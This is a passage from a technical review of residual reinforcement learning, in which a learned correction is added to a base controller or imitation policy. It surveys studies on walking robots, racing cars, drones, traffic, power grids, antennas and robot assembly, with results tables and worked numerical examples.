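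On the real robot, the system made more than 600 grasps an hour, with a throwing accuracy of 85 per cent. Zeng and colleagues found that the formula plus a learned correction threw much more accurately than either the formula alone or a network that predicted the whole throwing speed. The formula already accounts for distance, so the network doesn't have to relearn the effect of gravity for every new box position. This should help most at distances missing from the training data.

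### Walking

A walking robot has to choose where to put its feet and apply the right torque at each joint many times a second. Model-predictive control (MPC) can do both, but it relies on assumptions about the ground and when each foot will land. *Residual MPC*, by Jeon and colleagues, adds learned torques to those computed by MPC on the MIT Humanoid robot.

The planner chooses the robot's posture, speeds and ground forces for the next 12 steps. To keep the calculation short, it models the motion of the body as a whole and leaves out the torque limits of individual joints. It assumes that each foot lands flat at a scheduled time, and it does not prevent the knees from colliding. The residual policy adjusts only the ten leg joints. It observes the robot's state, the phase of the stride and, from the planner, only the cost of the current plan. When Jeon and colleagues also let the policy observe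 the planner's torques, it transferred less reliably to other simulators and to the real robot.

The planner and the policy both run 100 times a second. The policy outputs target joint angles, a simple controller turns them into torques, and the robot adds a tenth of these torques to the planner's. A policy that output torques directly learned much less well. Jeon and colleagues measured the target angles from a fixed standing posture. They also considered measuring the angles from the planner's targets, and a policy trained that way learned equally well, but if the planner's calculation failed, its bad targets would carry over into the correction.

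Running a planner during training is slow. An earlier project ran its planner only two or three times a second on large clusters of ordinary processors, and still needed weeks of training. Jeon and colleagues moved the calculation to a graphics processor, which can solve many planning problems in parallel. One simulation step for 1,000 robots takes about half a second. Each update uses 24 steps and takes 12 seconds, about eight times as long as without a planner. Training still took hours, but needed only a single desktop computer.

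In simulation, the residual extended the range of speeds that the robot could follow by about 78 per cent forwards and backwards, 12 per cent sideways and 9 per cent in turning. When the robot turned at 2.5 radians per second using the planner alone, its knees collided. The combined policy avoided this by raising the body and changing the path of the swinging leg.

A policy trained from scratch with the same reward reached a similar range of speeds, but the robot glided across the floor by tapping its feet very fast instead of walking. This exploited the way the simulator calculates contact, and Jeon and colleagues think it would be unlikely to work on a real robot. The residual policy kept the planner's stepping pattern and produced lower peak torques and ground forces. A base controller can therefore make up for an incomplete reward, as it did in the connector experiments.

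The combined policy was trained only on flat ground, but it also crossed uneven ground, where the planner alone fell almost immediately. Its feet sometimes caught on terrain with larger steps, so Jeon and colleagues raised the planner's foot height from 7.5 to 15 centimetres, and the robot stepped higher without retraining. An ordinary end-to-end policy has no such setting for an engineer to adjust.

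Just before a foot was due to land, the residual torques pointed in almost the opposite direction to the planner's, so the residual was more than a small addition. The planner's torques were meant for a flat landing at a fixed moment, while the learned policy used the ankle to land and push off in stages. On the real robot, Jeon and colleagues demonstrated walking forwards, sideways and in turns. They kept these tests mild to avoid damaging the robot, so the evidence for rough ground and fast turns comes from simulation.

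Two other walking projects apply the correction before the planner acts. In *RL-augmented Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bipedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2025), a learned policy changes the planner's model of the robot, the path of the swinging leg and the duration of each step. *A Modular Residual Learning Framework to Enhance Model-Based Approach for Robust Locomotion* (2025) corrects the planned footsteps and gives the planner an estimate of its model's error, which the planner treats as constant over the whole plan. In both designs the planner can account for the correction, so it is less likely to counteract it.

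A simulator can also provide a direct target for the residual, much as a landing position does for a throw. In *Efficiently Learning Robust Torque-based Locomotion Through Reinforcement with Model-Based Supervision*, Yan, Egle and colleagues (2026) run two copies of a walking controller during training. One has noisy measurements and an inaccurate model, as it would on a real robot. The other, called the oracle, has the simulator's exact values for the robot's state, masses and motor delays. The difference between their torques is the correction the residual should supply. In the running example, an oracle that knows the push would output −0.5x − 0.2, so the target for the residual would be −0.2 in every state.

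The training objective combines PPO with a term that makes the oracle's correction more probable, weighted ten times as heavily as the PPO term. The finished policy runs without the oracle and has to infer the hidden conditions from past measurements. Yan and colleagues report greater robustness in simulations of three two-legged robots. The oracle can only provide corrections for errors included in the simulator, such as added mass, weaker motors or sensor noise.

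### A simulated device for leg rehabilitation

Devices that move a patient's leg through an exercise are difficult to model because every patient's leg is different. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Residual DDPG-Augmented Computed Torque Control* studies a simulated device with three joints, corresponding to the hip, knee and ankle, and three cables that can pull but not push. The base computed-torque controller uses a model of the leg's masses and lengths to calculate the torques for the desired motion, and adds feedback to correct errors. A DDPG residual can change these torques by up to 5, 3 and 2 newton-metres at the three joints.

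In the main test, the simulation raised the leg's mass and related values by 10 per cent for four seconds, then applied random torques for another four. The residual reduced the average position error from 22.1 to 12.8 millimetres, or 42 per cent. Without disturbances, it reduced the error by 21 per cent. The study did not compare the residual with a policy trained from scratch, but it did compare it with a disturbance observer. Over four paths, the observer reduced the average error from 24.6 to 20.8 millimetres, while the residual reduced it to 7.2. However, the limit on the observer's corrections was only a fifth of the limit on the residual's, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

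The residual could reduce tracking error while making movement less safe. On a circular path, it cut the error by 45 per cent but raised the number of recorded joint positions outside the permitted range from 44 to 101. The reward included tracking error and the size of the correction, but not the joint limits. In a repeat of this test, the researchers reduced the residual as the knee approached its limits. Violations fell from 102 to 47, the same number as with the base controller alone, but 37 of these were new violations at the ankle, and the error rose from 12.1 to 17.5 millimetres.

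The choice of checkpoint, a version of the policy saved during training, also mattered. Among 23 surviving checkpoints, the one used in the main test had an average tracking error of 12.2 millimetres and 1,031 violations over a series of tests. Another had a slightly larger error, 12.7 millimetres, but no violations. Someone selecting a policy by tracking error alone would miss this difference.

The benefit also depends on the strength of the motors. In a separate simulation with a limit on the force in each cable, the average errors were:

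| Largest cable force | Base alone | With residual |
|---|---|---|
| 50 N | 38.6 mm | 74.4 mm |
| 60 N | 22.5 mm | 22.8 mm |
| 70 N | 20.6 mm | 13.4 mm |
| 100 N | 20.6 mm | 13.2 mm |

The residual needs larger forces than the base. With a limit of 100 newtons, its force peaks at 86 newtons, compared with 66 for the base. Weak cables cannot deliver its corrections, and with a limit of 50 newtons it performs worse than the base. With a limit of 70 newtons, a response time of 30 milliseconds was enough to make it less accurate than the base.

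The researchers ran only a simulation, with no hardware or patients, and they do not claim to have shown patient safety, medical benefit or readiness for a physical device. The force limits and delays are assumptions, and the model omits cable stretch, pulley friction, and any pushing back or voluntary movement by the patient. The researchers add that a test with no recorded violations would not justify a claim about how likely a patient is to be safe.

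### What makes a robot task suitable

In most of these tasks, the base controller gets the motion roughly right and leaves an error that is hard to model but small enough to correct. In the puzzle task, the untrained residual sometimes inserted the block by random noise alone, so the demonstrated path was already very close. The same is true of the robot arm whose residual cancelled fast disturbances that its observer missed, and of many corrections to imitation policies. Walking is a partial exception because the learned torques sometimes oppose the planner's, but the planner still supplies the stepping pattern.

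A small correction cannot remove every obstacle. Liu and colleagues point out that a residual cannot create space on a shelf that has none.

A residual also takes time to train and test, and this work has to be done after changes to the base. *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge* (Yoneda, Schaff and colleagues, 2021) describes how this affected the team's entry in a competition for a three-fingered robot. The robot had to move an object to a series of target positions, first in simulation and then on real hardware. The base searched for a workable grip, planned a path for the object and moved the fingers along it, using a force controller to keep the grip steady. A residual trained with PPO in simulation corrected the finger positions and torques.

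In the second phase, which used a real robot and a cube, Yoneda and colleagues reused the residuals from the simulated phase without retraining, although they had since changed the base. These are the average scores over ten trials, where a score closer to zero is better:

| Difficulty | Planner and force control | With residual |
|---|---|---|
| Target on the ground | −7,973 | −8,018 |
| Target at a fixed height | −13,559 | −7,167 |
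| Target anywhere in reach | −13,842 | −8,812 |
| Target with a set orientation | −23,517 | −20,448 |

The scores varied so much between trials that the smaller differences could be due to chance. For targets on the ground, a hand-written adjustment of the fingertips at the end of the movement helped far more than the residual, improving the score to −2,673. Adding the residual to that version slightly worsened the average, to −3,330.

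The final phase used a much smaller block, and the cameras estimated its position less reliably. Yoneda and colleagues had written software to train residuals under varied simulated conditions, but they ran out of time to train and test them with the finished controller. They won the phase without a residual, using the planner, the fingertip adjustment and ordinary joint control.

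## Where is it used in vehicles, power grids and industrial plants?

Besides robot arms and legged robots, researchers have tried residuals on racing cars, drones, road traffic, electricity grids and mobile-phone antennas. The car and drone studies include trials on real machines, though small ones. The traffic, grid and antenna studies ran only in simulation. None of these studies reports a residual in routine commercial or public use.

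The operator of such a system usually has a working controller already and cannot let an algorithm experiment freely. *Model Based Residual Policy Learning with Applications to Antenna Control* (Eriksson Möllerstedt, Russo and Bouton, 2022) points out that gathering data from a live phone network can be costly, slow and excessively risky. With a residual, the existing controller stays in place, and the operator can limit the correction or switch it off. In the running example with the push of 0.2, if a bad residual has moved the machine away from 0.4, the machine returns there once the operator switches the residual off.

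### Racing cars

Much of the vehicle research uses a one-tenth-scale car with a laser scanner that measures the distance to the track walls. Trumpp, Hoornaert and Caccamo (2023), in *Residual Policy Learning for Vehicle Control of Autonomous Racing Cars*, simulated such a car. Their base controller, pure pursuit, picks a point 0.82 metres ahead on a precomputed racing line and steers along the arc that leads to it. The racing line also includes a planned speed. They used PPO to train a residual that could change the steering angle by up to 0.05 radians, about 12 per cent of the car's maximum, and the speed by up to 1 metre per second. They chose these limits for safety, to stop the residual from dominating the controller.

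Training covered nine tracks and about 2,000 laps. Lap times fell by 2 to 7 per cent on those tracks and by 2 to 5 per cent on three others. A faster speed plan might have achieved part of this gain, because the residual added close to its maximum of 1 metre per second most of the time and slowed the car only occasionally, mainly before the tightest point of a bend. Trumpp and colleagues compared the residual only with the original controller.

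The car also slid more, with its largest slip angle (the angle between where it points and where it is going) rising from 0.27 to 0.43 radians. If the correction is switched off in the middle of a bend, pure pursuit, which assumes that the tyres do not slip, takes over a car that is sliding more than it ever would have under pure pursuit alone.

*Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, which trained residuals on a real track, dealt with this problem by handing control to the base controller early. If the car left the track or pointed too far away from the racing line's direction, the software switched off the residual. The base controller then steered the car back to the line, and learning resumed. The permitted angle grew after each completed lap and shrank each time the car left the track.

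The residual could change the steering by up to 0.15 radians, out of a range of 0.42, and the speed by −0.5 to +2 metres per second. It trained on the car's own processor for one battery charge, or 20 to 33 minutes. Adding it to the best of the three base controllers cut the average lap time from 10.50 to 9.56 seconds, and from 13.45 to 12.50 seconds on more slippery tyres. But the controller alone drove 20 laps in every setting without leaving the track, while the car with the residual left the track up to five times before completing 20 clean laps, mostly by clipping corners.

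A policy trained from scratch eventually became faster than the base controller too. After three battery charges, or 82 minutes, it averaged 9.97 seconds, which was still slower than the residual policy after one charge.

The residuals did not transfer reliably to a second track. One of three beat the base controller there without further training, but the researchers had to stop the other two runs because the car kept leaving the track. After another battery charge of training, the transferred policies were 4.7 per cent faster on average than policies trained only on the second track, but had also trained for twice as many battery charges.

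Trumpp, Hoornaert and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization*, used the base controller only as a temporary aid. Their car executes

u = (1 − α) × base action + learned action

where α rises from 0 to 1 over the first quarter of training. In the running example at x = 1, raising α from 0.2 to 0.3 shrinks the base's contribution from −0.40 to −0.35, so the learned part has to supply another −0.05. The algorithm collects trials with the old α and changes it just before updating the policy. PPO then compares the recorded actions with what the new mixture would do, and the update shifts the learned part to make up the difference.

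Their main base controller needs to know the car's position on a map. The finished policy does not, because it steers from the laser scan, the car's speed and its rate of turn. They trained it in simulation on 15 tracks and tested it on six more. The table gives the average time for five laps, including a five-second penalty for each collision:

| Method | Training tracks | New tracks | Collisions per lap, new tracks |
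|---|---|---|---|
| Base controller | 53.9 s | 53.7 s | 0 |
| From scratch | 49.9 s | 51.8 s | 0.07 |
| Ordinary residual | 49.8 s | 58.0 s | 0.22 |
| Base faded out | 46.2 s | 47.1 s | 0 |

The ordinary residual's poor result on new tracks comes from one track, modelled on Istanbul, where it averaged 1.24 collisions per lap. On each of the other five, it was slightly faster than the base controller. The base controller alone never crashed in Istanbul, so including a reliable controller did not ensure that the combined controller would be reliable on an unfamiliar track.

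On a real track not used for training, the policy whose base controller was faded out finished five laps in 30.5 seconds. A policy trained from scratch took 34.4 seconds, and a simple controller that steers towards the widest gap took 40.2 seconds. The real-world results do not include the ordinary residual policy or the map-based controller. Fading out the base controller removes it as a fallback, and Trumpp and colleagues acknowledge that the finished network lacks the verifiable constraints of a classical controller.

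### A drone in strong wind

In *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, Pries and Ryll (2025) added a learned correction to a controller for a four-rotor drone. The base controller compares the drone's position and speed with the planned path and calculates the acceleration the drone needs. A neural network adds its correction to this acceleration, and the rest of the controller then tilts the drone and sets its thrust to achieve the corrected value.

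As in the design by Barbara and colleagues, the network takes prediction errors as input, so it cannot undo the stability that the base controller provides if the model is exact. It also receives upcoming points on the path, which do not create a feedback loop because they do not depend on how the drone moves. Pries and Ryll trained the network by differentiating through a simulator instead of by trial and error. They used a large set of looping paths and random forces of up to 20 newtons, nearly three times the weight of the 0.72-kilogram drone.

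In simulation, the correction made little difference on paths that the drone could physically follow. On three paths that demanded more thrust than the motors could deliver, it reduced the base controller's error by 41 to 78 per cent. Model-predictive control did better still on two of the three. The correction helped more when an outside force of 15 newtons pushed the drone during 30 test flights:

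| Controller | Average error, excluding crashes | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Base alone | 0.65 m | 2 |
| Model-predictive control | 0.71 m | 8 |
| Base with learned correction | 0.34 m | 1 |

The one crash does not contradict the stability proof, because the proof assumes that the base controller can stabilise the drone under any bounded disturbance, which is impossible with limited motor thrust. The base controller alone crashed twice under the same force.

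Pries and Ryll then flew a real drone along a racing path in strong wind, without retraining the network. The drone stayed closer to the path than it did with the base controller alone or with model-predictive control. They flew it in a test arena with accurate position measurements, which a drone outdoors may not have. The complete controller needs about 0.6 milliseconds per command on one core of an ordinary processor, compared with about 3 milliseconds for model-predictive control.

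### Traffic at signalised junctions

A few automated cars can influence the traffic around them because the drivers behind have to follow. *Generalizing Cooperative Eco-driving via Multi-residual Task Learning* (Jayawardana, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this effect to reduce emissions at traffic lights. The base controller is designed to avoid stopping. If a car is 200 metres from a light that will turn green in 20 seconds, the controller aims for 10 metres per second, so that the car arrives as the light changes. It ignores other vehicles, including any queue at the light.

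The residual corrects the car's acceleration. It observes the neighbouring vehicles, the state of the light and features of the junction such as its speed limit. Jayawardana and colleagues trained one policy with PPO for nearly 600 artificial junction approaches. The table shows the change in emissions from all vehicles, compared with simulated human driving:

| Method | 20% of cars automated | All cars automated |
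|---|---|---|
| Base controller | +13% | −25% |
| From scratch | +64% | +96% |
| Residual | −14% | −29% |

When one car in five was automated, the base controller increased emissions and cut the number of vehicles getting through by 30 per cent. Adding the learned correction reversed both effects, raising the number getting through by 8 per cent. Learning from scratch did worst when every car was automated. Jayawardana and colleagues suggest that one badly driven car holds up those behind it, which can make training collapse.

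The benefit shrank in more realistic simulations. In *Multi-residual Mixture of Experts Learning for Cooperative Control in Multi-vehicle Systems*, Jayawardana, Li and colleagues (2025) modelled nearly 5,000 traffic scenarios with data from junctions in Atlanta, Dallas–Fort Worth and Salt Lake City. They tested each city with 30 per cent and with 100 per cent of cars automated. The 2024 method, with a standard speed-advice controller as its base, reduced emissions by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent. In three of the six settings, it did worse than the speed-advice controller alone.

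Speed advice works well in light traffic but poorly in congestion, so a single residual has to correct very different mistakes. In the 2025 method, the network selects one of five base controllers at each step, which are speed advice, a model of human driving, gentle acceleration, gentle braking and doing nothing. If it selects doing nothing, the residual becomes the whole action. This method reduced emissions by 5.9 to 14.4 per cent.

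When the network had only one base controller, the choice of controller had an inconsistent effect. A residual on top of constant gentle acceleration reduced emissions by 8.7 per cent in Atlanta with all cars automated, but by almost nothing in the other five settings. Jayawardana and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the variation. They also mention a field experiment in which 100 automated vehicles smoothed traffic on a highway, but they do not describe its controller as a residual.

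### Voltage in electricity grids

Solar panels and other small generators can push the voltage in a local grid outside its permitted range. The inverters that connect them to the grid can supply or absorb reactive power, which delivers no net energy but raises or lowers the voltage. An operator with a model of the grid can calculate inverter settings that keep the voltage within its limits and waste little power. But the operator rarely knows the electrical properties of every line exactly.

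Liu and colleagues used this calculation as the base controller in their simulations. They deliberately gave it a wrong model, multiplying the resistance and reactance of every line by 1.5 in two networks and by 1.3 in the third. They then trained the residual with SAC, using a reward that penalized power loss in the lines and voltages outside the limits. They trained a separate critic for each penalty because power loss and voltage violations behave differently and are easier to learn separately.

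The residual method benefited an operator mainly in the early days. For the first ten of 300 simulated days, the residual stayed close to zero while the algorithm collected data, so the grid ran about as well as with the base controller alone. Learning from scratch performed much worse in this period. By the end, learning from scratch had overtaken the base controller and was only slightly behind the residual method, so the residual method's large percentage gains over learning from scratch were small in absolute terms.

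Multiplying every line's values by the same number makes the model's error unusually simple. An operator might estimate that number from measurements and correct the model without reinforcement learning. Real errors would differ from line to line, which could make a learned correction more useful but also harder to learn. The policy also received the voltage at every point in the network, so a real grid would need sensors or reliable estimates at each point.

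### Tilting phone antennas

Tilting a mobile-phone antenna changes how far its signal reaches and how much it interferes with neighbouring antennas. Eriksson Möllerstedt and colleagues simulated 21 antennas serving 1,000 users. At each step, the policy could change each antenna's tilt by up to one degree, and the reward combined coverage, signal quality and capacity.

The method can correct the hand-written rules that network engineers use, but the experiments started from trained policies. One policy was trained in a simulation without buildings, and the other in a simulation with base stations 400 metres apart instead of 500. Both performed poorly in the test network, with average rewards of 508 and 126.

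To save trials, the algorithm also learned a model that predicts the effect of a change in tilt. It then trained the residual on short sequences generated by this model. With the first base policy, the methods took roughly this long to converge:

| Method | Steps in the simulated network |
|---|---|
| SAC from scratch | 9,000 |
| Residual without a learned model | 9,000 |
| Learned model without a base policy | 7,500 |
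| Residual with a learned model | 5,500 |

The residual alone gave a better start but did not shorten training. Eriksson Möllerstedt and colleagues think a good starting policy makes the learned model more useful. However, the policy with the lower reward was no worse as a base, and the combined method converged with it after about 4,000 steps.

They also prove a lower limit on the corrected policy's performance. If the base policy was trained in the same network and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the limit is

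return with correction ≥ return of base − √(2ε)/(1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and ε measures how much the correction changes the probabilities of the actions (their Kullback–Leibler divergence). With γ = 0.9, no return can exceed 10, and the subtracted term already reaches 10 at ε = 0.005. For a bell-shaped distribution of actions, that corresponds to shifting the average by a tenth of a standard deviation. The limit therefore guarantees nothing about larger corrections, and a poor base policy is likely to need them.

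### Drives and other industrial machines

The 2021 method of constrained residual reinforcement learning for mechatronic systems reduces its limit on the learned correction as the base controller's output shrinks. This is useful to operators of motor drives because a faulty network cannot start a machine that the controller is holding still.

da Silva Lima and Bessa (2026), in *Learning-based control of a single-DOF Aero system*, apply a learned correction to a rotor-driven machine that moves about one axis. The base uses feedback linearisation, which calculates the machine's known nonlinear forces and cancels them, so that what remains is easier to control. The learned part estimates and cancels the forces that the model leaves out. They derive the control law from a Lyapunov analysis to keep the system stable despite model errors and disturbances.

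Their learning algorithm, REINFORCE with a baseline, makes an action more likely if the return that followed was higher than expected. In the running example, where a single extra push raised the return from −1.6 to −1.38, the algorithm would credit the push with +0.22. Subtracting the expected return makes the updates less noisy, which matters here because the correction keeps changing while the machine runs. These ongoing changes also mean that an engineer cannot test the final policy before putting the machine into service, whereas the racing and drone researchers could.

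Evidence from large process plants is thinner. The distillation column that Anderson and colleagues controlled with a learned correction was also a simulation.

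## What changes when the base is a trained policy or a person?

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 still adds a residual to a base action, but the base action comes from an imitation policy instead of a designed controller. This policy is often a large neural network that turns camera images into actions. Researchers freeze it and train only the residual, because retraining a large network takes a lot of computing time and can ruin what it already does well.

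An engineer can no longer analyse the base when it is a trained policy or a person. The controller u = −0.5x halves the error wherever the machine is. A network might learn the same rule from demonstrations in which x stayed between 0 and 1, but those demonstrations don't determine what it would output at x = 1.5. Small mistakes can carry the machine outside the demonstrated range, and more mistakes follow because the network has no examples of how to get back. Stability proofs that rely on a designed base do not cover such a network.

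In return, nobody has to write a controller or build a system that measures where every object is. Someone demonstrates the task, and the network learns from the recorded images and movements.

### A base that learns from images

Alakuijala and colleagues tried this in 2021 on seven simulated tasks, using either a six-jointed arm or a dexterous hand on a moving arm. The residual policy received the base action, the robot's joint readings and the base network's visual features, so it did not have to learn image processing from a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

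The base policies succeeded in roughly 30 to 90 per cent of trials before residual training. Adding the residuals improved on this with little or no early drop in performance, and shortened successful trials by an average of 21 per cent, or about two seconds. Learning from scratch with the same images and reward almost never succeeded. Alakuijala and colleagues still consider a classical controller a good choice where demonstrations are scarce and the robot can measure its surroundings accurately.

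### Correcting every step of a longer plan

Many newer imitation policies predict a chunk, a sequence of actions that the robot executes before the policy gets a new observation. Chunks help a policy copy long tasks, but the robot cannot react in the middle of one.

Suppose a policy in the running example was trained on demonstrations that had no push and commits to chunks of eight actions. From x = 1 it plans −0.5, −0.25, −0.125 and so on, which would bring x almost to 0 if there were no push. But the push adds 0.2 at every step, so x ends at about 1.6 and returns to about 1.6 at the end of every later chunk. With the ordinary controller, which observes x at every step, x settles at 0.4.

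A residual of −0.2 at each step would cancel the push, and a policy could choose all eight corrections in advance. But if something knocks the machine after the second step, only a residual that observes the state at every step can respond before the chunk ends.

ResiP, the method in *From Imitation to Refinement*, adds such a residual to a diffusion policy. This kind of network starts with random numbers and removes noise in several rounds to produce a sequence of actions. The base predicts 32 actions and executes 8 of them, which takes 0.8 seconds in most of the tasks. It learned each task from 50 demonstrations. PPO then trained the residual in simulation, with a reward only when two parts were correctly joined.

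The researchers also retrained a simpler chunked network directly with PPO, treating each chunk as one large action. The table gives success rates in per cent over 1,024 trials, using the best saved version of each policy:

| Task | Diffusion base | With residual | Simpler base | Simpler base, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attach one table leg | 54 | 98 | 45 | 70 |
| Assemble a round table | 12 | 94 | 5 | 38 |
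| Assemble a lamp | 7 | 97 | 8 | 32 |
| Hang a mug on a rack | 26 | 88 | 21 | 23 |
| Insert a peg | 5 | 99 | 2 | 4 |
| Insert a part with two arms | 33 | 93 | 7 | 30 |

The base often failed by pushing a table leg down before it was aligned with the hole. The residual moved the leg slightly sideways and delayed the push until the leg was aligned. Collecting more demonstrations helped less than adding the residual, and an imitation policy trained on 10,000 demonstrations assembled the round table in 56 per cent of trials.

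Correcting each step also worked better than correcting whole chunks. On the table leg, a residual that corrected a chunk at a time learned more slowly and levelled off at 92 per cent. When random forces disturbed the parts, success fell by 12 percentage points when the residual corrected every step and by 19 to 26 points with the chunked methods.

The residual depended on the base to bring the parts close together. In the three furniture tasks, when parts started up to 5 centimetres from their usual positions rather than up to 1.5, the combined policy succeeded in only 70 to 77 per cent of trials. It did learn to grip the table foot from the side when it could not reach the centre, although the demonstrations showed only grips from above.

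This residual needs the exact position of every part, so it ran only in simulation. For the real robot, the researchers trained a new image-based policy on about 400 successful simulated runs and 40 real demonstrations. The new policy attached the table leg in 5 of 10 trials in one test condition and 6 of 10 in another, compared with 2 and 3 for a policy trained only on the real demonstrations.

### Limiting where the residual explores

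Policy Decorator limits exploration by bounding the residual and phasing it in gradually. Yuan and colleagues tested it on eight simulated tasks, from stacking cubes to turning a pen in a robot hand. The two base policies were a diffusion policy and Behavior Transformer, which chooses among clusters of actions.

When the policies received the objects' positions, Policy Decorator brought both bases close to perfect success on all the tasks where they had room to improve. An unrestricted residual improved the diffusion policy on three of six tasks but did badly with Behavior Transformer. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the diffusion policies were robust enough to succeed occasionally despite random corrections, which gave the algorithm rewards to learn from. The refined policies also moved smoothly, while those trained by reinforcement learning alone were jerky.

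The schedule in Policy Decorator depends only on how long training has lasted. Dodeja and colleagues also make it depend on the state. Their robot executes

base action, if uncertainty < τ

base action + residual, otherwise

with a threshold that falls during training:

τ = U e^(−t/k)

Here t counts training steps, U is the starting threshold and k sets how slowly the threshold falls. Uncertainty can be measured by the distance from the current state to the nearest state in the demonstrations, or by how much several separately trained base policies disagree.

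Suppose the demonstrations in the running example cover x from 0 to 0.5, with U = 0.5 and k = 200,000. At x = 0.8 the distance is 0.3, so the base acts alone there for about 102,000 steps before the residual is added. In a state only 0.01 from a demonstration, the residual is not added until about step 782,000. Exploration therefore begins where the base has the least experience and spreads to the rest. If the threshold stays constant, the residual can never correct mistakes in familiar states, and in tests the policy's performance stayed near the base's.

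Dodeja and colleagues compared this rule with Policy Decorator on simulated tasks such as moving a can and fitting a square nut over a bolt. Their method learned faster in every comparison, although Policy Decorator was still improving in some of them when training stopped. Performance dipped early on, as it often does with residuals.

The rule assumes that the base is usually right in familiar states. This assumption failed in two versions of a kitchen task where the demonstrations included aimless play. The distance measure gave no improvement over the base because a state could be familiar even when the recorded action was not useful. Measuring disagreement between policies worked better in these tasks.

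### Training on a real humanoid

Ankile and colleagues trained residuals on a real robot with two arms, two five-fingered hands and 29 controlled joints. Their method, ResFiT, starts with a chunked base policy, which chooses actions for 30 steps at a time, and corrects each step separately. The residual therefore chooses 29 numbers at a time, one for each joint, whereas retraining the base would mean choosing 870.

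In one task, the robot had to pick up a small woolly ball and put it in a container. The base had learned from about 1,000 demonstrations with four objects, and it handled the ball worst. The success rate rose from 14 to 64 per cent after 134 trials, or about 15 minutes of robot movement. In the other task, the robot had to pass a soft package from one hand to the other and put it in a container. The success rate rose from 23 to 64 per cent after 343 trials, or 76 minutes.

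Ankile and colleagues compared the policies in pairs from identical starting positions, without the evaluator knowing which policy was running. This protects the comparison from changes in lighting and from evaluator bias. The robot needed more human help than the training times suggest, because a person judged every trial and reset the scene afterwards.

Their simulated tests also show when the base is needed. On the square-nut task, the residual exceeded 90 per cent success, and so did the same learning algorithm with the same demonstrations but no base. On a longer task, in which a humanoid loads a coffee machine and closes its lid, every method without chunks failed. Policies trained without a base also tended to move faster and more aggressively than would be acceptable on a real robot.

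Ankile and colleagues regard dependence on the base as ResFiT's main limitation, because the method cannot learn a fundamentally different way to do the task. The sideways grip that ResiP learned suggests the residual has some freedom, but that grip was a variation within the base's plan.

### Using a person's corrections

Someone usually has to supervise a real robot while it trains, and two methods from autumn 2026 put that person's interventions to use.

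In *Res-HIL*, a person takes over when the robot is about to fail and hands back control once it has recovered. The difference between the person's action and the base action becomes a target for the residual. The three steps before the takeover also receive penalties of 0.018, 0.03 and 0.05, in that order. These penalties are small compared with the reward of 10 for success, but they occur much more often early in training.

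The researchers tested it on a real arm, starting from 20 demonstrations per task. They compared it with HIL-SERL, which also uses takeovers but learns a complete policy. Online training lasted 20 minutes for the easy peg task and 45 minutes for the others. The table gives final success rates in per cent:

| Task | Base, 20 demonstrations | Base, 100 demonstrations | HIL-SERL | Residual with takeovers |
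|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg, easy | 36 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Insert a peg, hard | 28 | 60 | 94 | 96 |
| Fit a lid, one edge first | 44 | 80 | 84 | 100 |
| Route and plug in a cable, two cameras | 46 | 80 | 0 | 88 |
| Route and plug in a cable, three cameras | 70 | 92 | 0 | 100 |

The residual had its clearest advantage on the cable, where the robot had to pass an obstacle before reaching the socket. HIL-SERL matched the residual on the pegs. It was also faster across the three peg and lid tasks, taking 2.0 to 2.7 seconds per successful insertion, compared with 2.7 to 6.0 for the residual. In some lid trials, HIL-SERL pushed the lid straight through the opening, which the researchers counted as a failure because it could damage the parts. If they had accepted those trials, HIL-SERL would have reached 100 per cent on the lid.

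In the same experiment, ResFiT's base policies, trained on 100 demonstrations, succeeded in 60 to 92 per cent of trials by themselves. After residual training, they succeeded in 4 per cent of trials on the easy peg and in none on the other tasks. The residual had evidently ruined a working base, and performance did not recover within the training time. Ankile and colleagues' humanoid improved within a similar time, so the difference may be due to the precision these tasks require or to how each group set up the method.

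Copying the person's actions improved performance the most. On the easy peg task, the full method reached 100 per cent in 8 minutes. After 30 minutes, it had reached only 20 per cent without the copying term and 92 per cent without the penalties.

Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, use human corrections differently. The corrections determine when the residual may act and in which directions, while the reward determines the correction itself. The robot executes

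base action + g × Bz

where g is 0 or 1, B contains a few directions of joint movement, and the residual policy chooses the numbers z.

A classifier sets g by recognising the five steps before a person intervened. Its training excludes the steps during the intervention, because by then the person has already moved the robot into a different state. In ten unaided runs, a classifier trained on the interventions themselves never switched the residual on, while the one trained on the preceding steps switched it on in all ten.

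The directions in B come from the proportions in which the corrections move the joints. If a person always turned the shoulder twice as far as the elbow, one number would describe every correction to those two joints. On the real robot's seven-joint arm, two or three directions accounted for at least 96 per cent of the squared size of the corrections, so the residual policy could search over two or three numbers instead of seven.

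With 8 to 10 corrected runs per task and two rounds of practice, the average success rate rose from 33 to 75 per cent. Successes in 12 trials rose from 7 to 12 for stacking trays, from 3 to 7 for placing a marker in a groove, and from 2 to 8 for stacking cups. Chance could explain the marker result alone, but not the overall gain. A policy that copied the human corrections succeeded 3 times with the trays, 5 with the marker and 3 with the cups, so it did worse than the base on the trays.

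### Can a residual learn by copying alone?

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a residual should copy a person's corrections. Guo and colleagues argue that copying fails if the residual policy receives the base action as an input, which may explain the conflict. Their own residual learns entirely from takeovers, with no reward, so it is not reinforcement learning.

Suppose the machine in the running example is at x = 0.4, the base outputs −0.2, and a person outputs −0.6, which takes the error to 0. The target for the residual is then −0.4. A network that receives the base action b can fit this target with the rule −b − 0.6. The sum is then −0.6 whatever the base outputs, so the network cancels the base's contribution and has to predict the person's complete action, which is harder. Guo and colleagues prove that, if the network can represent any function of its inputs, learning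 the residual is equivalent to learning the complete action.

They therefore give the residual policy the images, the joint positions, and the size but not the direction of the base's planned movement. In a simulated task of attaching a soft pad to a target area, this raised success from 57.5 to 95 per cent. When the base action was added as an input, success fell to 40 per cent, lower than with the base alone.

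The copying policy that Singh and colleagues tested received the base action, which may be why it performed so poorly. But the residual in *Res-HIL* receives the base action too, and copying helps it greatly. That residual also learns from rewards and is penalized for large corrections, either of which could discourage it from cancelling the base action.

### Residuals on vision-language-action models

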